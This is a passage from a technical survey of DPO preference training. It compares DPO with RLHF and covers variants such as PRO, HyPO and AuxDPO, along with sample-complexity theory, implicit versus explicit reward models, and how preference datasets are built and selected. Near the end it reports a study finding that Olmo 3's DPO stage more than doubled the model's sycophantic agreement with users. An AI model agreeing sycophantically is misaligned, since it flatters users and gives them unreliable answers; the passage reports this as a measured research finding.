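*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) traces the problem to how developers compute the loss. Averaged over every possible pair of answers, the DPO loss splits into two terms. The first raises or lowers each answer's log probability according to how often it beats the others. The second keeps the policy close to the reference model across all answers and needs no labels. In practice, DPO estimates both terms from the labelled pairs alone, so the second term restrains only the difference between the two answers in each pair. Comparisons covering every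 possible answer would solve this, but no dataset can contain them all.

Their method, PRO, approximates the missing restraint by treating all the unlabelled answers to a prompt as one extra answer. This answer's probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled answers, so PRO needs no new text. In the version for preference pairs, PRO compares the extra answer with each labelled one and sets the target preference at 50:50. In the example above, the extra answer's implicit reward is almost exactly zero, because the two labelled answers have tiny probabilities under both models. If both labelled answers fall in probability, the added comparisons have losses of 0.77 and 0.98 before weighting. If the chosen answer rises instead, both losses are 0.71, so the two states no longer have the same total loss.

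When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on conversations, DPO's answers grew much longer during training and their quality fell, while PRO's stayed stable. PRO's gain on Mistral-7B was modest. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed GPT-4 model and the score is corrected for length, the best DPO run won 18.4% of the time and the best PRO run trained on pairs won 20.2%.

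### Rankings that training rarely corrects

DPO can also leave the rejected answer more probable than the chosen one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measure this with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they examined scored below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42% on one set of held-out pairs, or 54% when log probabilities were divided by answer length. Dividing by length matters because chosen answers tend to be longer, and longer answers have lower probabilities.

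Staying close to an imperfect reference model would explain some of this, so they used the formula with α to calculate what perfect training would achieve. For Zephyr, the result without length correction was 90% to 100%, depending on β. These figures are probably too high, because the calculation counts a unanimous vote from the available raters as near-certainty, but the gap is still too large for the KL penalty to account for all of it.

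When Pythia-2.8B was trained with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the loss fell steadily. But by the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

Let c be the log probability of the rejected answer minus that of the chosen one under the reference model. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss falls below −log σ(βc). With β at 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to about 0.44 if c is 6, and to about 0.05 if c is 30, which is a modest gap for long answers. More pairs might help by delaying overfitting, but Chen, Malladi and colleagues recommend a stronger reference model or fresh on-policy pairs.

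A policy can get better at ranking a fixed set of answers while getting worse at writing its own. In the same study, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Later, as the weights moved further from their starting point, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes "premature satisfaction", in which the gradient weight shrinks while the rejected answer is still more probable than the chosen one. Suppose β is 1, and the reference model's log probability for the chosen answer is 3 below that for the rejected one. When training has narrowed the gap to 1, the rejected answer is still more probable, but the margin relative to the reference model is already 2, so the gradient weight has dropped to 0.12.

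The paper's correction, HyPO, replaces the reference model's gap with zero whenever that model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. The weight in the example becomes σ(1), or 0.73, about six times its value under DPO. For every other pair, HyPO is identical to DPO.

A stronger reference model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues found that a Llama-3-8B model that had already been through preference training still favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. Adding more pairs wouldn't change the weight that the loss gives to each one.

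In a controlled comparison, HyPO and DPO started from the same Llama-3-8B model and used the same settings. HyPO raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4%, won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO, and took about as long to train. Adding supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers to DPO raised ranking accuracy only to 56.3%.

The headline result is a larger average relative improvement of 41% over DPO across two benchmarks and four models, but this version of HyPO also used a better reference model and a fixed extra margin. For the Llama base model on AlpacaEval 2, DPO scored 24.3%, HyPO without these additions scored 28.8%, and the full version scored 34.7%, so the additions account for more than half of the gain.

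Whether DPO stops too early depends on the goal. In the example, a margin of 2 already implies that 88% of raters would prefer the chosen answer. If the true figure is 73%, DPO has made the margin too large, and the best policy under the RLHF objective would leave a gap of 2 in favour of the rejected answer. HyPO departs from that objective on these pairs to rank the chosen answer higher. It also makes stronger updates when the reference model is right and the label is wrong, so Yuan and colleagues warn that it may amplify severe label noise.

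### Uneven numbers of comparisons

The previous section described a policy with one adjustable number and three answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Raising the first answer's probability lowers the second's, so the policy cannot match all three rewards. Gopalan and colleagues tested how the result depends on the number of times each pair was compared. The counts in the table are for first against second, second against third, and first against third.

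| Counts | Method | Final probabilities | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 1.90 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO-Positive | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 1.97 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 2.20 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 2.20 |

With uneven counts, the 50 comparisons between the first and third answers dominate the loss, and DPO makes the best answer the least likely of the three. More comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't help. With even counts, DPO makes the best answer the most likely, even though there are only half as many comparisons. It still ranks the third answer above the first, although the first is better. A policy flexible enough to represent all three rewards could get the whole order right.

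Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO as a remedy, which adds an adjustable offset to each answer's implicit reward during training. Unrestricted offsets could fit the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that leave the best policy under RLHF unchanged, at least for small departures from the reference model. In the example, the first two answers must have equal offsets, because the policy can only shift probability between them and an equal bonus to both does not change which policy is best.

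With β at 1, AuxDPO ends with implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 gives totals of 1, 2 and 0, which have the same gaps as the true rewards. All the comparisons now fit at once, so the result no longer depends on how many comparisons there are of each pair.

With real models, AuxDPO needs two offsets for every preference pair and enforces the restriction approximately, one batch at a time. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 32.6% after DPO-Positive and 39.3% after AuxDPO. But AuxDPO used about 82 gigabytes of memory on most of the GPUs in their setup, compared with 29 for DPO.

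## When DPO needs more comparisons than a reward model

RLHF and DPO can train on the same pairs with a loss of the same form, and in an idealised setting they produce the same policy. In practice, RLHF often produces a better policy from the same comparisons. One explanation is that a policy must learn a more complicated function than a reward model. Another is that DPO's implicit reward depends too much on the exact words of an answer. Either would raise DPO's sample complexity, the number of labelled comparisons it needs to reach a given accuracy, but by how much is far less certain.

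### Why a reward model shouldn't help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum at every stage. Fitting the reward model then gives DPO's implicit reward, and the best policy for that reward is the one DPO already has. If the objective includes a reference model, the network must also be able to represent that best policy. The result holds for any number of comparisons.

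Information theory supports the same conclusion. A reward model gets all its information about people's preferences from the comparisons, so fitting it can lose information but can't add any. Sampling new answers from the policy doesn't add any either, because the reward model rather than a person labels them.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, cite several experiments in which RLHF outperformed DPO. Xu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks when it used large batches, normalised its scores and slowly updated the reference model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on Tülu 2 models and found that RLHF can outperform DPO when it has a good reward model. But PPO also generates new answers during training and uses a different optimiser from DPO, so these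 comparisons don't isolate the reward model's contribution.

### Counting what each method has to estimate

A natural place to look for the difference is the number of quantities that each method estimates from the data. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, worked this out for a simplified case. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that an answer's true reward is a weighted sum of d_R known features. The log probability of each answer is a weighted sum of d_P features, apart from a normalising term. With n comparisons, the policy's average true reward then falls short of the best possible by an amount on the order of

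√(d_R / n) for RLHF, and d_P / (βn) for DPO.

The KL penalty also adds a term to both methods' error bounds, and this term grows with β. Setting β near √(d_P / n) balances the two terms in DPO's bound and brings their total to about √(d_P / n). The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to the number of reward weights in RLHF and policy weights in DPO. If the policy has four times as many weights, DPO's bound requires four times as many comparisons.

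Reward models can be much smaller than policies. Ouyang and colleagues trained a policy with 175 billion parameters using a reward model with 6 billion. The theory concerns weights on fixed features, and a language model learns most of its features from ordinary text, so this difference in size doesn't mean DPO would have needed 29 times as many comparisons.

When the reward and the policy have the same number of weights, these bounds give neither method an advantage. Shi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the linear bandit, a model in which the policy picks a whole answer in one step, whereas a real language model writes one token at a time. If the reward and the policy use the same features in the bandit, the same weights are optimal for both, and the sample complexity is the same.

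### What a policy must learn before the answer ends

When a policy picks its first token, the rest of the answer doesn't exist yet, so the best choice depends on what is likely to follow. Shi and colleagues split the formula for the best policy into one factor per token:

best(token) ∝ ref(token) × exp(q / β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and both probabilities depend on the text so far. For the last token, q is the reward of the finished answer. For any earlier token,

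q = β × log(average of exp(q_next / β)),

where the average runs over the next tokens that the reference model might write. So q measures the reward that a token tends to lead to, with extra weight on the best continuations.

Suppose β is 1 and every answer has two tokens. A good second token earns a reward of 2 and a bad one earns 0, while the first token has no effect on the reward. The first token can be X or Y. The reference model goes on to a good second token 90% of the time after X, but only 10% of the time after Y. Then

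q(X) = log(0.9 × e² + 0.1) ≈ 1.91, and q(Y) = log(0.1 × e² + 0.9) ≈ 0.49.

The ratio of X's probability to Y's is about 4.1 times as high under the best policy as under the reference model. A reward model only has to identify a good second token, and its score doesn't need to depend on the first.

Swamy and colleagues describe the same asymmetry. Computing a policy's q values takes only a logarithm, but finding the best policy for a reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO adjusts the policy directly, so it has to learn the q values from the comparisons. RLHF uses the comparisons only to learn the reward, then finds the policy through reinforcement learning.

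This matters most when the reward is sparse, meaning that only a few features affect it. For example, people might choose between phones mainly on price and a handful of other features. But q also depends on how the reference model tends to continue, which may involve every feature, so q can be dense even when the reward is sparse.

### A two-token task

Shi and colleagues prove this for an artificial task in which the model writes two tokens, each with d features. The true reward is a weighted sum of these features. Only k of the first token's d weights are nonzero, where k is much smaller than d. The second token has only one nonzero weight, but the feature it multiplies includes a weighted sum of all the first token's features.

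A reward model takes both tokens as input, so it needs only k non-zero weights for the first token. The policy picks the first token before the second exists. The expected reward from the second token depends on all the features of the first, so the policy needs a dense set of up to d weights for the first token in addition to the k sparse ones.

The table gives the errors after n comparisons, omitting constants. The error is the squared difference between the true and estimated reward gaps, averaged over the pairs in the dataset.

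| Model | How it is fitted | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | At most k weights may differ from zero | k log d / n |
| Reward model | Penalty on the total size of the weights | √(k log d / n) |
| DPO policy | Ordinary maximum likelihood | d / n |

No other way of fitting the policy can guarantee a faster rate than DPO's d / n, provided n is at least on the order of d², up to logarithmic factors.

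The proof assumes some unusual conditions. Every answer in the dataset is one token written twice, and both methods start with the correct weights for the second token. The reference model's choice of second token doesn't depend on the first, and the comparisons cover all the feature directions about evenly. The theorem doesn't extend directly to answers of three or more tokens, though Shi and colleagues argue that the intuition does.

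The fast rate in the first row also comes from a method that is hard to run, because finding the best k weights generally means searching through combinations of features. The penalty in the second row is practical, but halving its error bound takes four times as many comparisons, while the other two rates need twice as many. Once n reaches d², where DPO's floor applies, the practical method's guarantee is worse than d / n by a factor of at least √(k log d). The method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't prove that it beats DPO.

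Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, criticise the result because it relies on a non-standard reward model and an estimation method tailored to one particular true reward. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is specific. The theorem shows that a token-by-token policy can need more data than a reward model with the same number of weights, but it does not show that language models behave this way.

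### How large the difference might be

Real reward models seem to be fairly sparse. Shi and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues' finding that an effective reward model on top of frozen features can have k / d between 4.2% and 7.5%. They don't give d for those models, but 4,096 is a common hidden vector length in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With that value, log d is about 8.32, and dividing DPO's rate by the fast rate for reward learning gives the following ratios.

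| Share of non-zero weights | k | k log d | d / (k log d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 172 | 1,431 | 2.9 |
| 7.5% | 307 | 2,555 | 1.6 |

If the constants were equal, a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons would match DPO trained on 16,000 to 29,000. The constants are unknown, so the true ratio could be larger, or there could be no difference. Although k is 13 to 24 times smaller than d, the logarithm offsets most of that advantage.

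Because of the condition on n, the proof of DPO's lower bound also doesn't cover datasets of the usual size. When d is 4,096, d² is about 17 million comparisons, while UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs.

Shi and colleagues also prove bounds on how far the final policy falls short of optimal. For a dataset of size n, their upper bound on RLHF's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, while their lower bound on DPO's shrinks faster, as 1/n. With enough data, DPO's lower bound drops below RLHF's upper bound, so these bounds can prove that DPO does worse only over a limited range of dataset sizes.

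Shi and colleagues tested the prediction on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which answer is better and which is safer. Starting from the same fine-tuned GPT-2-large model (774 million parameters), they trained a reward model and a DPO policy on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of each type. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training pairs. As the number of comparisons fell, the explicit reward model learned both types of preference better than DPO's implicit reward did. This is the most direct evidence that DPO needs more data, but it comes from a small, old model whose training settings they hadn't tuned much. The test also measured how well each method learned the reward, not the quality of the policy's answers.

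### The same comparisons with and without a reward model

Swamy and colleagues did look at the answers. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used DPO as the optimiser throughout, so differences between DPO and PPO couldn't explain any gap. They used the same fine-tuned model and human comparisons to train both a policy, with ordinary DPO, and a reward model, which had the same architecture plus one linear layer.

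They then ran online DPO, which trains on the policy's own answers. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair. GPT-4o judged the finished policies, and each result covers three training runs.

Online DPO beat ordinary DPO with the same starting model, settings and number of training steps. It also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, and by more than a second pass over the original pairs did. Neither improvement used new human labels. When Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller and smaller parts of the dataset, the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points.

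These experiments hold the human labels fixed but not the computation, since online DPO needs an extra network and 25 new summaries per post. The gap in win rate also doesn't convert directly into a number of comparisons, because the conversion depends on how quickly each method improves with more data.

### Explanations that don't account for the whole gap

On-policy data covers the answers that the policy is likely to write, which might make it valuable in itself. But in these experiments, a reward model trained on the original comparisons labelled this data. Swamy and colleagues argue that it is unclear how such labels could help if they contain no new information.

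DPO may also be worse at keeping the policy close to the reference model, because it trains only on stored answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But their ordinary and online versions of DPO used the same form of penalty, and in earlier studies, adding a direct KL penalty to DPO didn't close the gap completely.

Another possibility is that extra samples make the optimisation easier, even when the existing data already determines the solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the fine-tuning data, which nearly tripled the training set for online DPO but barely changed the win rate.

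The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, and reward models might make better use of such varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from the fine-tuned model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO still improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, but when it started from the fine-tuned model, it only roughly matched ordinary DPO. They expected this match because the reward model was relabelling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already judged. The match also suggests that some of the original gap came from ordinary DPO training on other models' answers, and that on-policy pairs with good labels can make up for part of it.

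Finally, reward models may cope better with unfamiliar answers. They did in these tests, but they were also ahead on familiar ones. On held-out comparisons from the original dataset, the explicit reward model was the most accurate, followed by a policy whose log probabilities served as the reward, with no reference model, and then by DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when each picked the best of many newly written summaries. The explicit model's advantage on unfamiliar answers could follow from its advantage on familiar ones, but that wouldn't explain why it was ahead to begin with.

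### Checking a summary and writing one

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that there is a generation-verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is simpler than producing one. You can check a route through a maze by confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy that produces routes from any starting point needs the right turn at every junction.

Suppose training tends to find simple functions first, and needs fewer examples for them. Fitting a reward model then leads to a fairly simple reward, and the second stage of RLHF searches only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO has to search every policy the network can represent. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO without a reference model would find the same policy as RLHF if it searched only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, assuming the networks can represent the solutions.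 They know of no practical way to restrict the search other than training a reward model first.

This is compatible with the paper's equivalence theorem, which assumes that training finds the exact optimum among all the functions a network can represent. In practice, training favours some functions over others, so two networks of the same size can need different amounts of data.

Summaries seem easier to judge than to write. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better.

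Swamy and colleagues then tried to remove the gap. In one test, the model wrote two-word summaries, which leave very little to plan. GPT-4o supplied the training labels and judged the results. Online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by at most about 1 percentage point. Another test used summaries of normal length but ranked them by ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words match a human-written summary in the same order. A reward model can predict that score well only if it has effectively memorised the human summaries, and a policy with the same knowledge could write them out. Online DPO gave no improvement here, although an extra pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

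Both results match the prediction, but other explanations are possible. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. For ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to provide useful labels, and such a model would not help whether or not checking is generally easier than writing.

The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will close with enough comparisons, because the data would eventually determine the right choice at every point in an answer. If the hypothesis is correct, the steady gap of 10 to 12 points implies that the summarisation dataset is much too small to determine those choices.

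### Rewards tied to particular words

Razin and colleagues show that a generation-verification gap doesn't explain why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately than explicit ones. They accept that the gap may affect the policies that DPO and RLHF produce.

Their test case is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check, but finding one is widely believed to be hard. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, using pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the explicit model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit one 99.3%. But the policy behind the implicit reward couldn't write any valid routes, even for the networks in its training data.

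This is possible because an implicit reward measures only the change from the reference model. The policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model wrote a correct answer once in 10^20 attempts, the policy could rank answers perfectly and still write a correct one less than once in 10^15 attempts.

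Razin and colleagues instead blame DPO's reliance on token-level cues. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden vector for the complete answer. A training step raises the score of any answer whose vector is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's. Since answers with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, the score of a paraphrase of the chosen answer usually rises too. DPO's implicit reward comes from the probabilities of specific tokens. Making one wording more likely may not raise the probability of another wording of the same idea, and may even lower it, because the two compete for the same place in the text.

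Suppose every answer is a single token, the hidden vectors stay fixed, and the training pairs compare only "Yes" with "No". The normalising term cancels between the two answers, so training changes only the vectors for those two tokens. For a new pair, such as "Sure" and "Never", the two implicit rewards remain equal however long training lasts, so the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% if a tie counts as half. The explicit model can rank the new pair correctly if the hidden vectors already separate agreement from disagreement.

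The result was even starker in a small experiment with full-length answers and all the weights trainable. The prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed, labelled as chosen, and four that disagreed. They trained both kinds of reward model from each of four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit ones about 2%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models' rankings of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

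The gap is smaller with realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of mathematical comparisons. They measured how often each reward model ranked new pairs correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
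| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Another mathematical dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did much better than implicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They also did better on new UltraFeedback pairs, which Razin and colleagues attribute to the variety of wording within the dataset. But implicit rewards were about 10 points better when models trained on general chat had to judge mathematics and code. This result counts against the claim that explicit reward models always generalise better, and Razin and colleagues leave explaining it to future work.

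They also ruled out two differences in how the scores are computed as causes of the gap. The gap remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward. It also remained when they trained the explicit model on the hidden vectors for every token, instead of the usual single vector for the complete answer.

DPO might need extra comparisons because it relies on token-level cues. If learning about one wording does little for another, the dataset has to cover more of the ways to express each idea. Adding new wordings would then help DPO much more than repeating similar answers. An explicit reward model can get some of that coverage from what the language model learned before preference training.

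### When the reward model is the weak link

Two-stage RLHF depends on a reward model that can represent what people prefer. Shi and colleagues show that with unlimited data, DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the policy can represent the optimum but the reward model can't represent the true reward. RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the optimum. AuxDPO is meant to address this second case.

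One of their examples has two good answers with a true reward of 1 and a bad answer with a reward of 0. The reference model gives all three the same probability. The reward model is restricted to scoring the bad answer halfway between the two good ones. Raters have no preference between the good answers, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score, however many comparisons are collected. RLHF therefore leaves the policy where it started. With β = 1, DPO on a fully flexible policy reaches probabilities of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, which raises the average reward from 0.67 to 0.84.

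Experiments with GPT-2-large followed the same pattern. When Shi and colleagues trained only the reward model's last block and its scoring layer, online DPO did better than RLHF. When they gave RLHF the true reward and froze the first half of the policy's blocks, RLHF did better. DPO in these tests used the true reward to label newly written answers, so the first result shows that a weak reward model can hurt RLHF, but not that ordinary DPO on stored pairs would have beaten RLHF.

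Nika and colleagues find a similar pattern in their linear setting. If no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, RLHF has an error that more data can't remove. DPO also has an extra error, but a suitable β can shrink it.

Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's win over PPO in the 2023 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three epochs. A weak reward model can't fully explain the result on the film-review task, where DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the true rewards.

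## How many pairs are used and which ones matter

Public datasets for DPO typically hold between 60,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and most of the recent ones were built without people comparing the answers. It is unclear from theory how many pairs DPO needs. The size of these datasets is a poor guide too, because several research groups have matched or beaten the results from a large dataset with far fewer pairs.

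### Sizes and labels

The dataset sizes below come from four papers. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) lists four public datasets. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five, including TuluDPO from the Tülu 3 project. It describes a set of 190,000 pairs as 30% smaller than TuluDPO, so TuluDPO has about 270,000. The figures for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, come from the training report *Olmo 3* (2025) and from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

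| Dataset | Pairs | What decided the winner |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | People |
| TuluDPO | about 270,000 | A language model as judge |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 260,000 | Model size for 125,000, a GPT judge for 125,000, plus 10,000 multi-turn pairs |
| Olmo 3 Think | 200,000 | Model size |
| Helpful and Harmless | 170,000 | People |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | Automatic scoring |
| Skywork | 77,000 | Automatic scoring |
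| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | GPT-4's scores |

"Model size" means that a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. No person or model judged the individual answers.

The effort needed to build a large preference dataset depends on where the labels come from. If a person took two minutes to judge each pair, 200,000 pairs would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Machine labelling instead takes computation to write the answers and, in most cases, to score them. No scoring is needed when the labels are based on model size.

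Extra pairs also add little if they reuse the same prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024) enlarged UltraFeedback to 383,000 pairs by adding more answers to the same 64,000 prompts. On average, the model trained on the larger set performed about as well as the one trained on 64,000 pairs. Adding new prompts noticeably improved performance.

### Why Olmo 3 still uses DPO

Olmo 3's developers used DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiers. More fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's answers made their reasoning model worse, but pairing those answers with much weaker ones and training with DPO improved it. The 32-billion-parameter version rose from 66.2% to 70.7% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and from 75.8% to 81.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 83.9% to 80.6%, but reinforcement learning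 then raised it to 89.0%.

More pairs did not always help. The developers tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate because they found that stopping early was important for good results.

These pairs are based on delta learning, the idea that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in the version that uses only two models. They started with the dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the answers and a language model judge picked the winners. Training on it raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. They then rewrote all the answers with a fixed pair of models, always choosing the larger model's answer as the winner. Averaged over several such pairs, the score fell by 0.14 points.

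They blame differences in style. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. A rule that looks only for bullet points, and guesses when both answers or neither have them, identifies the chosen answer with a probability of

0.5 + 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.3| = 0.75.

If the preferred responses use more bullet points, DPO can reduce its loss by learning to use them too. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because every batch has the same bias. Generating the pairs with more models did help most of the policies tested, even when model size alone still determined which response was labelled as preferred.

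Olmo 3's gains don't contradict this result, because its developers compared the model with its own earlier stage, not with one trained on judged answers from many models. There were few open reasoning models to build such a pool from. For Olmo 3 Instruct, they had more models to use and found that judged pairs and pairs based on model size each added some benefit. The choice of pairs can also affect behaviour that the benchmarks don't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports that the DPO stage more than doubled how often Olmo 3 7B agreed with users sycophantically, and that training on only the judged pairs led to less of this than training on only the pairs based on size.

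### Answers that never appear in the data

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a training step on the DPO loss doesn't change a good answer's probability if that answer can't appear in any comparison.

In the example used earlier to derive DPO, answers A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model gave them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Suppose the dataset compares A with B any number of times but never includes C. If each answer's score can change separately, DPO lowers A's implicit reward and raises B's by the same amount. With β at 1, the probabilities end near 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The ratio of B to A is exactly right, but C stays near 0.20 when the best policy would give it 0.53.

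The theorem doesn't hold exactly for a real language model, because the same weights determine the probability of every answer. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" also made "Yes" more likely. The preference labels don't control such side effects. A dataset needs good answers of the kinds the policy should learn to write, though it doesn't need to contain every good answer.

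Pan and colleagues show that training raises an answer's probability only if the answer wins more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict. If it wins 60% of its comparisons but the implicit rewards predict 70%, training lowers its probability.

### Good chosen answers matter more than bad rejected ones

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the preferred or the rejected answer in a pair matters more. For each of about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five answers and ranked them with a reward model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on different pairings of these answers. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7% before DPO.

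| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen answer added up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of at most 2.9. In a separate test, widening the quality gap by swapping the rejected answers and keeping the chosen ones identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7.

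Much of this gain came from imitation. Supervised fine-tuning on the best answers alone reached 35.8%. DPO reached 37.6% using the same answers as the chosen ones and answers newly written by the policy as the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues prove that with a small β, this form of DPO is approximately supervised fine-tuning with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model.

That also helps explain why Olmo 3's developers reached a different view. The Tülu 3 model still had a lot to learn by copying its chosen answers, so their quality mattered most, whereas Olmo 3 Think had nothing more to gain from copying and could improve only from the contrast between chosen and worse answers.

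Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen answers set a ceiling on what DPO can achieve. They derive this from a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently:

policy(y) ∝ ref(y) × (chosen(y) / rejected(y))^(1/β).

Here chosen(y) and rejected(y) are the answer's probabilities among the chosen and rejected answers. If β is 1 and the rejected answers are drawn from the reference model, the policy matches the distribution of chosen answers. At the usual β of 0.1, an answer that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected has its reference-model probability multiplied by 2^10, or 1,024, before normalising. The policy can then concentrate on the best of the chosen answers, so their average quality isn't a strict ceiling.

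### Keeping a tenth of the pairs

Qi and colleagues tested how much of a dataset DPO needs. They scored every pair by the gap between a preference-trained Llama 3 model's implicit rewards for the chosen and rejected answers. They then used the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps to train a different model, the Tülu 3 model that Pan and colleagues also used. Before DPO, that model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.57%. The two groups set up the benchmark differently, so their scores aren't comparable.

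| Dataset | Pairs kept | All pairs | Random 10% | Lowest-gap 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 38,500 | 17.84% | 16.58% | 17.92% |
| Skywork | 7,700 | 18.13% | 19.60% | 20.56% |
| UltraFeedback | 6,100 | 18.44% | 17.53% | 18.41% |
| RLHFlow | 10,000 | 18.74% | 18.57% | 19.85% |

The selected pairs did at least about as well as the full dataset every time, but random samples were nearly as good. Averaged over the four datasets, a random 10% of the pairs scored only 0.2 points lower than the full dataset, and carefully selected pairs scored 1.1 points higher than the random ones. Most of the reduction in data was therefore possible without any selection method, at least on this benchmark of general instructions.

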